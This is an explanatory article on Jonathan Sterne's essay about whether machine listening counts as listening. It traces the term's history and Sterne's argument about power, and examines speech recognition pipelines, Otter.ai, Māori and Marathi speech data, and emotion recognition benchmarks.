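# Jonathan Sterne's Essay "Is Machine Listening Listening?"

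## The essay, its author and the term "machine listening"

*Is Machine Listening Listening?* is a short essay by Jonathan Sterne (1970–2025), a scholar of sound and media at McGill University in Montreal. It appeared in October 2022 in *communication +1*, an open-access journal of communication studies. The essay is about machine listening, the automated analysis by computer of audio signals such as speech, music or street noise. Engineers and musicians have used the term since the early 1990s. Sterne asked what it means to say that machines listen, and argued that any theory of such listening must also be a theory of power.

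### Jonathan Sterne

Sterne joined McGill in 2004 and became its James McGill Professor of Culture and Technology. He did much to establish sound studies, the field that examines sound, hearing and audio technology in their cultural and historical setting. In *Professor Jonathan Sterne*, a memorial notice for his department, Straw and Ross call two of his books foundational: *The Audible Past* (2003), a cultural history of sound reproduction, and *MP3: The Meaning of a Format* (2012). The first book's idea of "audile techniques" bears directly on the later essay. Sterne used the term, as Benjamin Tausig explains in a tribute on the blog Sounding Out! (2025), for the ways of listening that people develop in response to new sound technologies. Because he regarded listening as a learned skill with a history, he was unlikely to find it obvious what a computer would have to do to count as listening.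 Sterne died on 20 March 2025, aged 54, according to *In memoriam* (2025) by CIRMMT, a Montreal music-technology research centre to which he belonged. He left an unfinished project on artificial intelligence and media, and McGill University's *Jonathan Sterne* lists a book from it, *The Sound of AI*, for posthumous publication.

Sterne had already written on the subject with the historian Elena Razlogova, in two studies of LANDR, a Montreal company that sells automated mastering (the final adjustment of a recording's sound before release). In the second, *Tuning sound for infrastructures*, Sterne and Razlogova (2021) argued that "mastering" means something different when LANDR does it than when a mastering engineer does.

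### The anniversary issue

The essay belongs to the volume "A Decade of Futures (of Communication)", which marked ten years of the journal *communication +1* and returned to the theme of its first issue in 2012. Royal (2022) announced the first half of the volume to a scholarly mailing list on 31 October, in *communication +1 Volume 9, Issue 1 out now*. Sterne's essay is listed last in the contents.

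*Introduction* (McDowell and Royal, 2022) describes the unusual terms the editors set for the issue. They invited earlier contributors, colleagues and others whose work they thought suited the journal, without issuing a call for papers. They told these authors to ignore the house style and asked them what it would look like to provoke the futures of communication. They also replaced the usual blind review, in which referees and authors do not know each other's names, with an open discussion about understanding and clarity. Some authors found the freedom daunting. The contributions ranged from three-page provocations to articles of ordinary length, and included manifestos and storytelling. Alongside Sterne's essay, the issue includes David Gunkel on whether robots should count as things or as persons, and Andrea Guzman on what scholars can learn from technologies that failed or that people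 declined to use.

Sterne wrote the essay to open a question for other scholars, as its editors had asked. It is therefore fair to judge it by the quality of its reasoning and the usefulness of its distinctions, but not to expect the interviews and side-by-side comparisons that went into the LANDR research. No anonymous referee reviewed the essay, so where its argument depends on factual claims about what audio software does, readers have to look for the evidence elsewhere.

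### What machine listening covers

The Machine Listening Lab, a research group at Queen Mary University of London, defines its field as using signal processing and machine learning "to extract useful information from sound". This broad definition covers a wide range of products. Voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa turn spoken requests into commands. Shazam identifies a song from a few seconds of audio. *Against the coming world of listening machines* (2020) gives Shazam as an example alongside audio tools for blind people. ShotSpotter uses microphones and software to detect gunfire and estimate where it came from, and by 2022 police in more than a hundred American cities had it.

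Other uses are easier to overlook. Google has sold home-security subscriptions that alert a customer's phone when a device picks up breaking glass, and Apple added a hand-washing timer to its watch that relies partly on the sound of running water. Walmart proposed using audio to score its employees' performance. These examples come from *'All possible sounds'* (Parker and Dockray, 2023), the fullest history of the field and its name. James Parker is a legal scholar at the University of Melbourne, and Sean Dockray is an artist and programmer. They acknowledge that their account is weighted towards the United States and would welcome one that covered France and Japan more fully.

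### From speech and music to a name

People have long written about "listening machines", meaning ear trumpets or phonographs. The term "machine listening", for something a computer does, is much newer than the work it describes. From the 1940s until about 1990, that work had two branches, one on speech and the other on music.

Money for speech research came mostly from the telephone company AT&T, through its Bell Laboratories, and later from the American military and IBM. In 1952 Bell had a device nicknamed Audrey that could recognise the ten spoken digits. It converted speech into a picture of its frequencies and compared the picture with stored averages of about a hundred utterances of each digit. This worked only if the engineers had prepared the device for that particular speaker. In 1971 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, started a programme in what it called speech "understanding".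 The agency wanted computers that would carry out spoken orders, so a project succeeded if the machine responded correctly, even if it got some words wrong. Two of the programme's systems, Hearsay II and Hear What I Mean, reached 74 and 44 per cent accuracy respectively. Researchers were therefore using the vocabulary of human hearing well before anyone spoke of machine listening, and for systems that did not perform especially well.

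IBM's speech group, formed in 1972, took the opposite approach. It wanted to build a machine that could take dictation and had little interest in what the words meant. Its researchers gave up on reproducing a human listener's knowledge of language. They treated whatever happens in a speaker's mind and body as unknown and predicted the words statistically from large amounts of text and speech. Much of the text for their first commercial product came from depositions in the government's antitrust suit against IBM. Speech recognition today descends largely from this statistical approach.

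Musicians took up the word "listening". In the 1970s James Moorer, at Stanford, adapted techniques from speech research to transcribe music automatically, and he looked forward to computers that would take their cues from the musicians they played with. By 1984 the composer Barry Vercoe, at MIT, was writing pieces for what he called "synthetic listeners". Robert Rowe, a doctoral student in the group Vercoe had founded, seems to have been the first to use the phrase "machine listening" in print. It appears in the title of his thesis, *Machine listening and composing* (1991), and in the subtitle of the book he made from it two years later.

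Rowe used "machine listening" narrowly, to mean the part of an interactive music system that analysed the input before another part composed a reply. He defined interactive music systems as those whose behaviour changes in response to musical input. His own system, Cypher, debuted at MIT in 1988, with the composer George Lewis on trombone.

Despite the term "machine listening", Cypher processed MIDI data rather than sound. MIDI, a standard that instrument makers introduced in 1983, reduces a performance to numbers such as the pitch of each note and how hard the player struck the key. The program's "listener" classified each note or chord by six features, including register, loudness and duration. Loudness was either loud or soft, and someone had to set the boundary by hand for each instrument. The program classified register as high or low relative to the range of pitches it had recently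 received. If five seconds passed with no notes near one end of that range, that end gradually moved inwards. Cypher left out tone colour, which Rowe considered a major part of how people understand music, because MIDI does not record it.

Rowe gave two reasons for modelling his listening program on people. Human beings are the only successful music listeners available to copy, and a program that sorts music by human categories is more likely to produce music that makes sense to a human audience. He also wrote that there is no generally agreed theory of what music listening is. Anyone who builds a machine listener therefore has to choose one, which makes the program stronger in that theory's terms and weaker in all others. Rowe's use of the word "listening" was modest. It described a design that borrowed from human listening for a musical purpose, so he could leave open whether the program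 really listened.

The term soon had a different use, as the name of a research group. In 1994 Rowe's old group at MIT, then called Music and Cognition, was looking for a new name. Two doctoral students, Dan Ellis and Michael Casey, discussed it by email, and Parker and Dockray print part of the exchange. Ellis had considered "Auditory Processing" and had been trying to get people to describe his demonstrations as "Machine Audition". He was unsure of the shades of meaning, but he knew that "music" in a group's title gave people preconceptions, which he wanted to avoid. He liked "Machine Listening" a lot, and the group adopted it.

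Many years later, Casey told the historians Parker and Dockray how he remembered the choice. "Audition" was a term from medicine and the hearing sciences, and for a group known for music it would suggest trying out for an orchestra. "Hearing" sounded passive, as in "hearing aid". He proposed "listening" because "it had connotations of attention and intelligence", which interested them all at the time. His account fits the 1994 email, in which Ellis weighs connotations. If he remembers correctly, the students chose the word because it suggested a mind at work. Outsiders could tell from it what the group hoped to build, and it widened the range of things the group could credibly work on.

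### All possible sounds

The theory behind that widening came from the psychologist Albert Bregman, who published *Auditory Scene Analysis* in 1990. Bregman asked readers to imagine two narrow channels dug into the shore of a lake, with a handkerchief stretched across each. Someone watching only the handkerchiefs must say how many boats are on the water, which is nearest, and whether the wind is blowing. Listeners solve a similar problem when they can tell from the vibrations of two eardrums that three people are talking while a machine hums behind them. Bregman thought that if psychologists could find the principles involved, a computer might be made to follow them, and he closed his book hoping that some reader would try.

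Several did, including Ellis, whose doctoral work tried to separate recordings of places such as a building site into the events a person would notice. For researchers of this school, speech and music were two kinds of sound among many. They also had a commercial argument. Speech recognition was moving from the laboratory into offices and homes, where other people talk and doors slam, and a recogniser that failed whenever two sounds overlapped had little practical use. Parker and Dockray date the start of machine listening as a coherent project to this point in the 1990s, when its object became everything that can be heard.

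Ellis moved to Google in 2015 and worked there on AudioSet, a collection of about two million ten-second YouTube clips that human annotators labelled by type of sound. Its scheme has 632 types, of which thirteen are sounds of the human voice, including speech. Parker and Dockray find the scheme enormously ambitious and comically arbitrary, with labels such as "music of Africa" and "inside, small room", which covers more than 76,000 clips. Ellis said in a 2018 talk that the ambition is "to cover all possible sounds". In some twenty-five years, the term "machine listening" had gone from naming one component of a program for live music to naming a field with no stated limit on what it might analyse.

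The term "machine listening" appealed to two students because it suggested intelligence, but not everybody in the field accepts it. Richard Lyon, a Google scientist who also worked on AudioSet, prefers "machine hearing" and associates "machine listening" mainly with music. Others have proposed "computer audition" or "intelligent audio analysis". Critics in the humanities have mostly kept "machine listening", and Parker and Dockray think they have good reason to, because "hearing" and "audition" sound biological and make the technology seem politically neutral, whereas "listening" already involves ethics and politics.

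Ellis had put a version of Sterne's question to an audience of engineers twelve years before the essay. On a slide in *Machine Listening*, Ellis (2010) asked what would count as a machine listener "and why would we want one?" The purposes listed included replacing people, surpassing people and robot musicians. Ellis then considered two candidates, answering "yes" for automatic speech recognition and "maybe" for separating one sound from another. In a later talk, *Mining Audio*, Ellis (2012) defined the field as extracting useful information from sound, and added "like animals do".

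## What the essay argues about listening, language and power

Ellis had asked what would count as a machine listener. Sterne, as quoted by McDowell and Royal, asks "what does it mean 'to listen' and to say that machines listen?" Before there were computers, people could already have asked what it means to listen. The second part of the question, which Ellis's lacks, is about how people talk about machines. Someone who decides that no computer has ever listened to anything might still want to know why engineers and advertisers say that computers do, and whether it matters when customers believe them.

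### Listening as a set of techniques

Sterne defined machine listening on the essay's first page as turning sound into data and then applying machine learning to the result. Stephen Neville quotes the definition in a doctoral dissertation, *Machine Listening, Unsettled* (Neville, 2026). The definition describes two operations on a signal and mentions no human capacity, such as attention or understanding, except the "learning" in "machine learning", a word engineers borrowed from people so long ago that few readers notice.

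Two pages after this definition, in a line that Neville quotes, Sterne described listening as "a set of techniques", which people can develop, repeat and change over the years. This applies the idea of audile techniques from *The Audible Past* to computers. A doctor learns to use a stethoscope, and a piano tuner learns to count the beats between two strings that are slightly out of tune. Both rely on equipment or on rules that somebody else worked out. If listening is made up of skills like these, a critic cannot simply say that real listening is natural and human and that computers lack it. This makes it hard to answer the title's question with a quick no, which the definition alone would have allowed. It becomes more useful to ask which techniques a system carries out, who devised them and what they are for.

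People also change how they listen to suit a machine. Neville describes research by the anthropologist Beth Semel on a project to build a smartphone app that would monitor speech and predict bipolar episodes. The app depended on human annotators whose work its users would never see. They had to ignore what speakers were saying and attend only to the acoustic patterns, which Semel calls "listening like a computer". Neville adds that nobody can do this completely, since people cannot stop understanding a language they know. The example supports Sterne's approach because people had to develop a new technique of listening before the software could do its part, so a strict division between human listening and machine processing would misdescribe the project.

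Sterne also wrote of a "scene in which the form, function, and meaning of listening is debated". Neville borrows the phrase and treats machine listening as another such scene. On this view, engineers, companies and critics are all helping to decide what the word "listening" will cover, so nobody can settle whether computers listen by checking them against a fixed definition.

### The claim about power

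The essay's best-known statement is that any theory of "the listening in machine listening" must also be a theory of power. McDowell and Royal present this as a warning and don't include the reasoning behind it, but the passages on technique suggest how Sterne could reach that conclusion.

A technique serves a purpose that somebody chooses. A person listening to a friend chooses that purpose themselves, but in a commercial audio system someone other than the listener usually does. One party makes the sound, a computer processes it, and the system's owner has decided what to record, which categories to sort it into and what happens afterwards. A description of the signal path from microphone to output can be accurate and still leave out the owner. In an article from the same autumn, *The Acousmatic Question and the Will to Datafy*, Sterne and Sawhney (2022) describe a "listening apparatus"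 that turns speech into data for a media corporation, a government or both.

Sterne's wording suggests that power is part of the theory of listening itself, whereas an engineer might treat it separately, as a social effect. The idea seems to be that nobody can say what a system is listening for without saying who wants the information. The claim can also be read more weakly, as advice that a full account should mention who controls the equipment, which few people would dispute.

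Sterne's claim about power concerns theories of listening and not every device, so cases that involve little power do not refute it. For example, someone might run a program on their own laptop to identify the birds in their garden. The program analyses sound, but it is hard to see much power at work. The claim would become empty if its defenders found power everywhere to the same degree. It is most useful for comparing systems that do the same thing to a signal. One voice-matching program might unlock its owner's phone, while another identifies a caller for the police. Sterne's theory would distinguish between these uses, whereas a purely technical theory would treat them as the same kind of listening.

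### What Sterne was teaching in 2022

The syllabus for Sterne's graduate seminar at McGill, *Sound and AI* (Sterne, 2022), gives some evidence of how Sterne was thinking that year. Its revision date is 12 January, nine months before the essay appeared. Because the syllabus had a different purpose, it can show what interested Sterne but not what the essay says.

The course description separates three uses of "AI", which can refer to real technologies, to claims about technologies or industries, or to "exploitative social relationships masquerading as automated technologies". Walmart's proposal to score its employees from audio could involve all three. It needs microphones and software that classifies sounds, which are real technologies. It also rests on the claim that the sounds of a shop floor are a fair measure of how well someone works. If managers then used the scores to put pressure on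 staff, the third use would apply as well, because an employer's decision would look like a reading from an instrument.

The distinction also helps in understanding the essay's title, "Is Machine Listening Listening?" The half of Sterne's question about what people say concerns claims about the technology, though the title sounds like a question about the technology itself. Sterne's class rule against "bullshit" required students to treat the claims of interested parties as open to interpretation. The rule would apply to a company's claim that its product listens.

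The seminar met on 14 February under the heading "As Power Listens", with readings on the East German secret police, race and listening in the United States, and noise in financial markets. Sterne asked students whether AI raises new political questions or extends conflicts already shaped by capitalism, racism and other forms of power. Starting with the secret police suggests the second answer, since people in power were listening long before they had machine learning.

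Two years later Sterne taught a revised version of the course. In *Critical Perspectives on Machine Listening*, Sterne (2024) calls machine listening "AI systems that process sound", which again avoids any human verb. One week is titled "It Doesn't Think Like a Person….Does It?" Its readings include an essay on why people want computers to improvise, by George Lewis, the trombonist who had played with Rowe's Cypher, and the opening of a book by Karen Levy about the surveillance of truck drivers at work. This unusual pairing suggests that Sterne thought the question of what a machine is like belongs with the question of who uses it on whom.

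### The trouble with human words

Anthropomorphic language, which applies words for human capacities to machines, causes trouble when it leads people to expect more than a system can do. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the risk as a possible mismatch between how human a system seems and how much evidence there is for the capacities people then attribute to it. Fluent language makes a system seem especially human because, until recently, only people could produce it at length, and listeners are used to inferring beliefs and intentions from it. The same habit makes a smart speaker seem more human when it answers in a pleasant voice.

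For Sterne's purposes, the word "listening" has a second problem, which would remain even if nobody overestimated the software. The sentence "The speaker is listening" names the device but leaves out the company that designed it and may keep the recordings. A person who hears it may wonder whether the device has a mind, when the more practical question is who receives the audio. The argument about language is therefore also about power, because attributing listening to the equipment makes it easier to forget the people who direct it.

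However, the word "listening" can also put people on their guard. Most of us would be more careful about what we said near a listening device than near an audio classifier, although the two might be the same object. Parker and Dockray prefer the term partly for this reason.

### Three meanings of "listen"

Writers on sound have often distinguished between senses of "listening". The French composer Pierre Schaeffer identified four modes, which *The language of sounds unheard* (2023) gives in English as listening, perceiving aurally, hearing and understanding. A rougher division into three is enough to test Sterne's argument. "Listen" can mean (1) responding to sound, (2) grasping what a sound means or experiencing it, or (3) finding something out on behalf of someone who wants to know. Neither this division nor the conclusions below come from the essay.

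The two test cases are a smart speaker in a kitchen and a person employed by the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, to identify voices on recordings. Sterne assigned a study of this kind of work, Karin Bijsterveld's 2021 article "Slicing Sound: Sonic Skills and Speaker Identification at the Stasi 1966–1989", for the "As Power Listens" week.

If listening means responding to sound, the speaker listens when it reacts to its wake word, and the Stasi employee listens when he or she reacts to a voice. By this broad definition, a lamp that switches on when someone claps also listens. The definition does exclude a system that talks about sounds much as a listener would but hasn't taken in any. *The language of sounds unheard* reports that ChatGPT's ratings of musical tone colour agreed with those of human listeners on most of the scales tested, although ChatGPT worked only from words. The paper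 calls it a "non-listening machine" and suggests, not very seriously, "to pretend to understand" as a new mode of listening for it.

The second meaning separates the two cases, at least at first. The Stasi employee understands German and has the experience of hearing it. When the smart speaker turns on the right lamp, it has connected some words with an action, but *Against the coming world of listening machines* puts "understood" in quotation marks for what Siri and Alexa do. Newer assistants built on large language models can follow much longer and vaguer requests, so the quotation marks are now harder to justify if "understood" means grasping meaning. But a correct answer is poor evidence of experience, that is, that the system felt or heard anything.

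However, a person can identify a speaker without paying attention to what the speaker says. Accent, pitch and rhythm may be more useful than the message, and somebody could in principle do the job with a recording in a language they did not know. A person doing this work still has experiences and probably still follows the conversation, but neither is the reason for employing them. The second meaning picks out a real difference between a person and a smart speaker, but an employer who only wants to know who is talking could ignore it.

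Under the third meaning, the two cases are alike again. The Stasi employee listens on behalf of the state. The smart speaker serves the person who wants the lamp on, and may also serve a company that wants the data. The kitchen case is more complicated because the customer both gives the orders and is recorded. The person the Stasi recorded gave no orders and got nothing in return.

Sterne's claim about power fits this meaning best. Unlike the other two, this meaning also explains why consent matters. For *We Otter Not*, an audio piece about the transcription service Otter, Sterne waited until the grades were in, then asked the 14 students of a seminar for permission to use the sound of their voices, but not what they said. Six agreed. The students' willingness did not depend on whether software can understand speech. Sterne remarked that under the same rules, Otter "would not have millions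 of voices to process".

The third meaning cannot define listening in general, because people also listen to music for pleasure and to rain for no reason, without wanting to know anything. It describes one sort of listening, common to secret police and much commercial audio software.

### Is the word harmless?

Engineers may reasonably reply that "listen" is a technical term, and that nobody in the field takes it to imply a mind. In *A History and Overview of Machine Listening*, Ellis (2010) equated listening with "getting useful information from sound" and broke it down into signal processing plus abstraction. *Machine Hearing* (2010), a paper from Google, used "hear" and "listen" freely, but for tasks that anyone could check, such as telling speech from music, working out the direction of a sound and learning which noises are worth attention. People already say that aeroplanes fly, though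 their wings don't flap, and that computers have "memory", though they don't recall the past as people do. If everybody knows what "listen" stands for, replacing it with a longer term would gain little.

Alan Turing made a similar move when he proposed the imitation game. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* recounts how he replaced the question "Can machines think?" with the testable question of whether a computer could do well in a written exchange with an interrogator trying to tell it from a human. One could likewise ask only whether a system does what a good listener would do. That is the right question for an engineer comparing two speech recognisers, who would waste time worrying about whether to call what they do "listening".

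Sterne's position allows two replies. A term that is harmless in a laboratory can still mislead shoppers. Ellis's audience had the definition on the slide in front of them, whereas somebody buying a smart speaker has only the ordinary word. Casey's memory of how the MIT group got its name also suggests that the word was not purely neutral, since its connotations were part of its appeal.

The second reply starts from Ellis's own slide, which adds that "useful" depends on what you are doing. A recording of a kitchen contains information that is useful to the cook, to an advertiser and to a burglar, and signal processing cannot determine which of them the system ought to serve. Even under the engineers' functional definition, somebody has to supply the purpose before anything counts as listening. This seems the better reply because it does not require Sterne to show that the word "listening"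 has misled anyone.

The essay's claim about power could be right even if the word "listening" were entirely harmless, which weakens the link between the two halves of its argument. A company that stopped using the word would still have the same microphones and recordings, and its customers would be no better able to refuse. The criticism of language adds a practical habit of asking who has been left out whenever someone says that a device is listening.

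## What audio systems do, and what documented cases show

A device that "listens" for breaking glass and a program that transcribes a meeting begin with the same few operations. Most of these are arithmetic, but at some points a person has to choose.

### One second of sound

A microphone turns changes in air pressure into a varying voltage, and a converter measures the voltage at regular intervals. Each measurement is called a sample. Speech systems commonly take 16,000 samples a second, so one second of sound starts as a list of 16,000 numbers.

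The program then cuts the list into short overlapping windows. Whisper, a speech recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022, uses windows of 25 milliseconds and starts a new one every 10 milliseconds, according to Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*. A window therefore holds 400 samples, and each window starts 160 samples after the one before. The number that fit into one second is

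(16,000 − 400) ÷ 160 + 1 = 98.5

Half a window is no use, so the program keeps 98, or a couple more if it pads the ends of the clip.

A Fourier transform measures the strength of each frequency within a window. *Optimizing Multi-Stuttered Speech Classification* (2024) describes the next steps. Overlapping filters add up the energy in neighbouring frequencies, and the program takes the logarithm of each total to keep loud sounds from masking quiet ones. The filters are wider at higher frequencies, and their spacing follows the mel scale, which psychologists derived from people's judgements of pitch, so the calculation already reflects some human listening. The original Whisper used 80 of these filters, so one second of sound becomes a grid of 98 windows by 80 frequency bands, or 7,840 numbers, called a spectrogram.

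The spectrogram goes into a trained model, a program whose internal settings engineers have adjusted automatically over a large number of examples. If the model's job is to name sounds, it produces a probability for each label it knows. A home-security device might give these figures, which are invented:

| Label | Probability |
|---|---|
| Breaking glass | 0.62 |
| Dropped crockery | 0.25 |
| Slammed door | 0.09 |
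| Anything else | 0.04 |

Somebody still has to decide how the device responds to the probabilities it calculates. If it gives a sound a probability between 0.60 and 0.70 of being breaking glass, the owner's phone rings with a threshold of 0.60 but not with a threshold of 0.70. A low threshold means that broken plates wake people up, while a high one means that the device misses some burglars, and acoustics cannot settle which mistake is worse.

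Whisper produces words instead of labels for sounds. One part of the model, the encoder, turns the spectrogram into a more compact description, *h*. Another part, the decoder, writes the transcript one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *Improving Rare-Word Recognition of Whisper in Zero-Shot Settings* (2025) gives the probability distribution for the next token as

pᵢ = P(yᵢ | y₍<ᵢ₎, h, c)

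Here yᵢ is the next token, y₍<ᵢ₎ are the tokens the decoder has already produced, and *c* is the prompt tokens, which specify things like the language and whether to transcribe or translate. Because each word depends on the words before it as well as on the audio, a recogniser can output fluent text that nobody said.

Thresholds also matter in dictation. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), a comparison of current dictation systems, found error rates of 0.8 to 2.5 per cent on normal speech in one of its tests. When people whispered, four systems left out between 26 and 32 per cent of the words, while the rest left out at most 3 per cent. For one of the four, Qwen, the testers had placed a separate speech detector, on its default settings, in front of the recogniser. When they relaxed those settings, the share of missing words fell from 32.2 to 5.7 per cent, so the detector had probably kept most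 of the missing words from reaching the recogniser.

### "Who is this?"

In the journal *Kalfou*, Sterne and Mehak Sawhney, a doctoral student at McGill who studied audio surveillance in India, asked what happens when companies and governments apply this technology to the human voice. They started from the question people ask when they hear a voice, "Who is this?", which the musicologist Nina Sun Eidsheim calls the acousmatic question. Eidsheim argues that the sound of a voice can never fully answer it, because much of what people attribute to a voice comes from the listener.

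The industry treats the voice as a source of many kinds of information that software can extract. One recording might yield the words, the speaker's identity, mood and health, and whether the speaker is lying. Sterne and Sawhney consider the assumption that the voice must contain information one of the most basic and most flawed in the field. They write that machines "quantify, classify, and predict" speech, and that the output is always a probabilistic guess.

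The glass detector's 0.62 fits that description, but so does nearly every other judgement about a sound. A speech recogniser that gets 98 words in 100 right is guessing, and so is an emotion recogniser that is right less than half the time. People can also be wrong when they think they recognise a friend on the phone. Engineers tend to treat this uncertainty as a fault that more data would fix. Sterne and Sawhney object instead to companies and states wanting to classify voices at all. They call this drive the "will to datafy". It differs from datafication, the practical work of measuring and recording, and a company can have the will even where few people yet own a smartphone that could record them.

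They also did not treat human listening as the only real kind. "Beware of simple oppositions between authentic human and inauthentic machine listening," they wrote, noting that generals in the American Civil War travelled with telegraph tappers. In a footnote, they explained that they used "listen" for computers simply to mean processing sonic data, and that all listening is a relational practice.

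Whisper's development supports the warning. The model was trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet with matching transcripts, many of which included the speaker's name. As a result, early versions guessed at speakers' names, and Radford and colleagues describe the guesses as plausible but almost always wrong. The model had picked up this behavior from the way people write transcripts, though nobody had intended it to answer Eidsheim's question. The team had to remove the behavior with further training on transcripts without names.

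### Otter.ai

During the pandemic, McGill held classes and meetings on Zoom. Sterne and Sawhney write that if the person who started a meeting turned on automatic transcription, the audio went to Otter.ai, a Silicon Valley company whose software converted it to text. People who are hard of hearing or working in a second language may need such captions to take part. Sterne explained to students the objections to automatic transcription, but still turned the captions on.

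The objections come mostly from Otter's terms of service as of April 2021. Customers kept ownership of their "User Content", but got no rights in the "Machine Learning" that the company generated while providing the service. Sterne and Sawhney concluded that Otter was building profiles of millions of speakers, who had no right to them. They compared this to having no right to see your own fingerprints.

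The terms support the point about ownership, but the evidence for lasting profiles is weaker. Otter's transcripts labelled people "Speaker 1" and "Speaker 2", which shows that the software tried to separate the voices in a recording. It could do that without being able to recognise any of them the following week. Sterne and Sawhney acknowledged that the company kept its methods secret, and they thought the science of voiceprints was hazy.

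They also suspected that Otter was paying people very little to correct transcripts by hand, although the company said that machine learning did all the work. The suspicion was based on studies of other AI businesses and was reasonable at the time. In their own example, a transcript of a call between Montreal and Kolkata, Otter misattributed words and seemed unable to tell how many people were talking. The transcript has one of them saying "where the money avani", probably a mistake for Mobile Vaani, an Indian telephone service they were discussing. Dictation software now makes so few mistakes on normal speech that a good transcript is no longer a sign that a person helped produce it.

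Sterne turned the same material into sound in *We Otter Not*. Coloured bands representing the spectrum fall down the screen while a woman reads from Otter's user agreement, somebody eats a noisy sandwich, and the students chatter, their voices so heavily processed that no words come through. This separation of the voices' sound from their words resembles the division in Otter's terms, which let customers keep their words and the company keep whatever it learned from processing them.

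Only six of Sterne's 14 students had agreed to this. The students could refuse without consequences, while most Zoom users could not refuse captions so freely. However, this was one small class, and the count doesn't separate students who refused from those who never replied.

### Collecting speech in Marathi and Māori

Engineers call a language "low-resource" when it has little recorded speech or text to train on. Sterne and Sawhney's other main case is a project that collected speech in one such language, Marathi, from villagers in Amale, people in the slums of Kolhapur and university students in Mumbai. The researchers reported that recordings from the low-income groups were as good as those from the better-off. Sterne and Sawhney argue that the work involved "soft coercion", because people who need the money are in no position to worry about rights to voice data. Some of the speakers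 had no smartphone or internet access, so they were unlikely to use anything the project led to.

Their preferred alternative was Mobile Vaani. A caller rings a number and hangs up, and the service calls back with a spoken menu. People who cannot read can get the information they need without the system having to analyse anyone's speech. But Mobile Vaani would not help somebody who wants to dictate a letter in Marathi. Speech recognition in a language requires recordings of people speaking it, whoever controls them.

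The Māori case shows that the speakers themselves can be the people in charge. Te Hiku Media, a tribal radio station in Kaitāia, New Zealand, runs a language-technology project called Papa Reo. OpenAI released Whisper with support for te reo Māori (the Māori language) after training it on 1,381 hours of the language, as Chandran (2023) reported in *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages*. Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues (2023) responded for the project in *OpenAI’s Whisper is another case study in Colonisation*. Its main questions, which Willison (2023) quotes, were where OpenAI got its indigenous data and who gave it the right to build on that data and release the result.

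Neville gives word error rates in te reo of 73 per cent for Whisper and 53 per cent for Papa Reo's system. This rate counts wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words actually spoken, so both systems transcribed te reo poorly. Neville does not say which recordings the comparison used, and the figures are now mainly of historical interest.

By 2024 the station had cut its system's error rate from 27 to 10 per cent on its own test set, according to *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024). The system's training data had grown from about 400 hours to 5,000. The 10 per cent figure can't safely be compared with the earlier 53 per cent, because the test recordings may well have been different.

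Whether a model appears to improve can depend on the test. In *Fit for our purpose, not yours*, Duncan, Leoni and colleagues examined the Māori part of FLEURS, a widely used multilingual test. It seemed to have only four speakers, two of whom pronounced the language poorly, reading sentences translated from Wikipedia. The translator had used *taumaha*, a word for physical or emotional weight, to describe heavy traffic. The station's own test has 37 speakers, and its most important part is recordings of four native speakers born before 1930, whose way of talking the community wants to restore. As the station's model got better at transcribing those elders, it got worse on FLEURS.

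Even on its own test, the station did not judge the model by error rate alone. Native speakers in the far north often pronounce *wh* as *h*, so that *whakarongo*, "to listen", sounds like *hakarongo*. One new version of the model had a lower error rate but started to split such words into gibberish. Leoni and colleagues report that the station held it back until the team had fixed the problem, partly by adding about 90 hours of speech with more regional variety.

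Te Hiku's work is datafication on a large scale, which is in tension with Sterne and Sawhney's suspicion of calls for more inclusive data. The station used recordings with permission, and it keeps its test set private to protect the community's control. Sterne and Sawhney close by suggesting the question "Who is this for?" in place of "Who is this?" Asking whom an archive is for is a better way to distinguish Te Hiku's from a technology company's than counting hours of recordings.

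Whisper has improved as well. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Multilingual Oral History Research* (2026) found an overall word error rate of 12.1 per cent for a later version on interviews containing English, Cantonese, Taishanese and te reo Māori. The overall figure is little guide to its accuracy in te reo. The model transcribed Taishanese poorly, and at one point wrote "or Dear", which nobody had said.

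### Emotion and lies

Sterne and Sawhney wrote in 2022 that there is "no evidence" that machine listening "is effective at detecting affect or lies". They compared such uses to phrenology, the old practice of reading character from the shape of the skull.

In a demanding 2025 test of emotion recognition, research teams trained systems on 84,260 short podcast clips and then used them to sort 3,200 new clips into eight emotions, including anger, contempt and surprise. According to *MATER* (2025), one of the entries, the new clips were evenly divided among the eight emotions. Random guessing would therefore score about 12.5 per cent. The measure was macro-F1, which combines how often a system is right when it labels a clip with a given emotion and how many of that emotion's clips it finds, then averages the results for all eight. The organisers' baseline, which used only the audio, scored 32.93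 per cent. *ABHINAYA* (2025) describes the system that came fourth with 41.81 per cent and reached 44.02 per cent after the deadline.

That is far better than chance, so "no evidence" is too strong, at least for emotion as other people hear it. It is also far from reliable. The better scores came from a system that used transcripts as well as sound. Two models the same team tried on sound alone scored 33 and 35.34 per cent. Some of the apparent ability to detect emotion in a voice may therefore come from the words.

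The larger difficulty is deciding what counts as a right answer. At least five crowd workers labelled each clip, and the test left out clips on which they could not agree, according to *Developing a High-performance Framework for Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge* (2025). The majority's choice became the label, as *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (2026) notes. Nobody asked the podcasters what they had felt. A high score would show that a system can predict what most listeners would say about a voice. This is close to Eidsheim's view that the listener supplies much of what a voice seems to contain.

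Some researchers preserve listeners' disagreement in the training labels. If three out of five people hear anger and two hear sadness, a majority vote records only anger. *Modeling speech emotion with label variance and analyzing performance across speakers* (2025) instead turned the votes into probabilities and trained a model to reproduce them. This represents the listeners' judgments more accurately, but it is no better evidence of what the speaker felt.

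The list of emotions is also a choice. *Charting 15 years of progress in deep learning for speech emotion recognition* (2025) used a well-known set of recordings of German children in which five experts had marked 11 emotional or communicative states. For a 2009 competition, researchers merged these into five classes, or sometimes two. James (2026), in *Developing Emotion-Based Speech Technology for the Māori Language*, describes a project with Te Hiku Media that began by asking Māori speakers which emotions they heard in audio clips and arrived at 16 categories. One, *pai* (roughly "good" or "well"), has no direct English equivalent. Many of the 16 differ measurably in features such as pitch and loudness, but this result is preliminary and comes from one professional actor reading 224 sentences.

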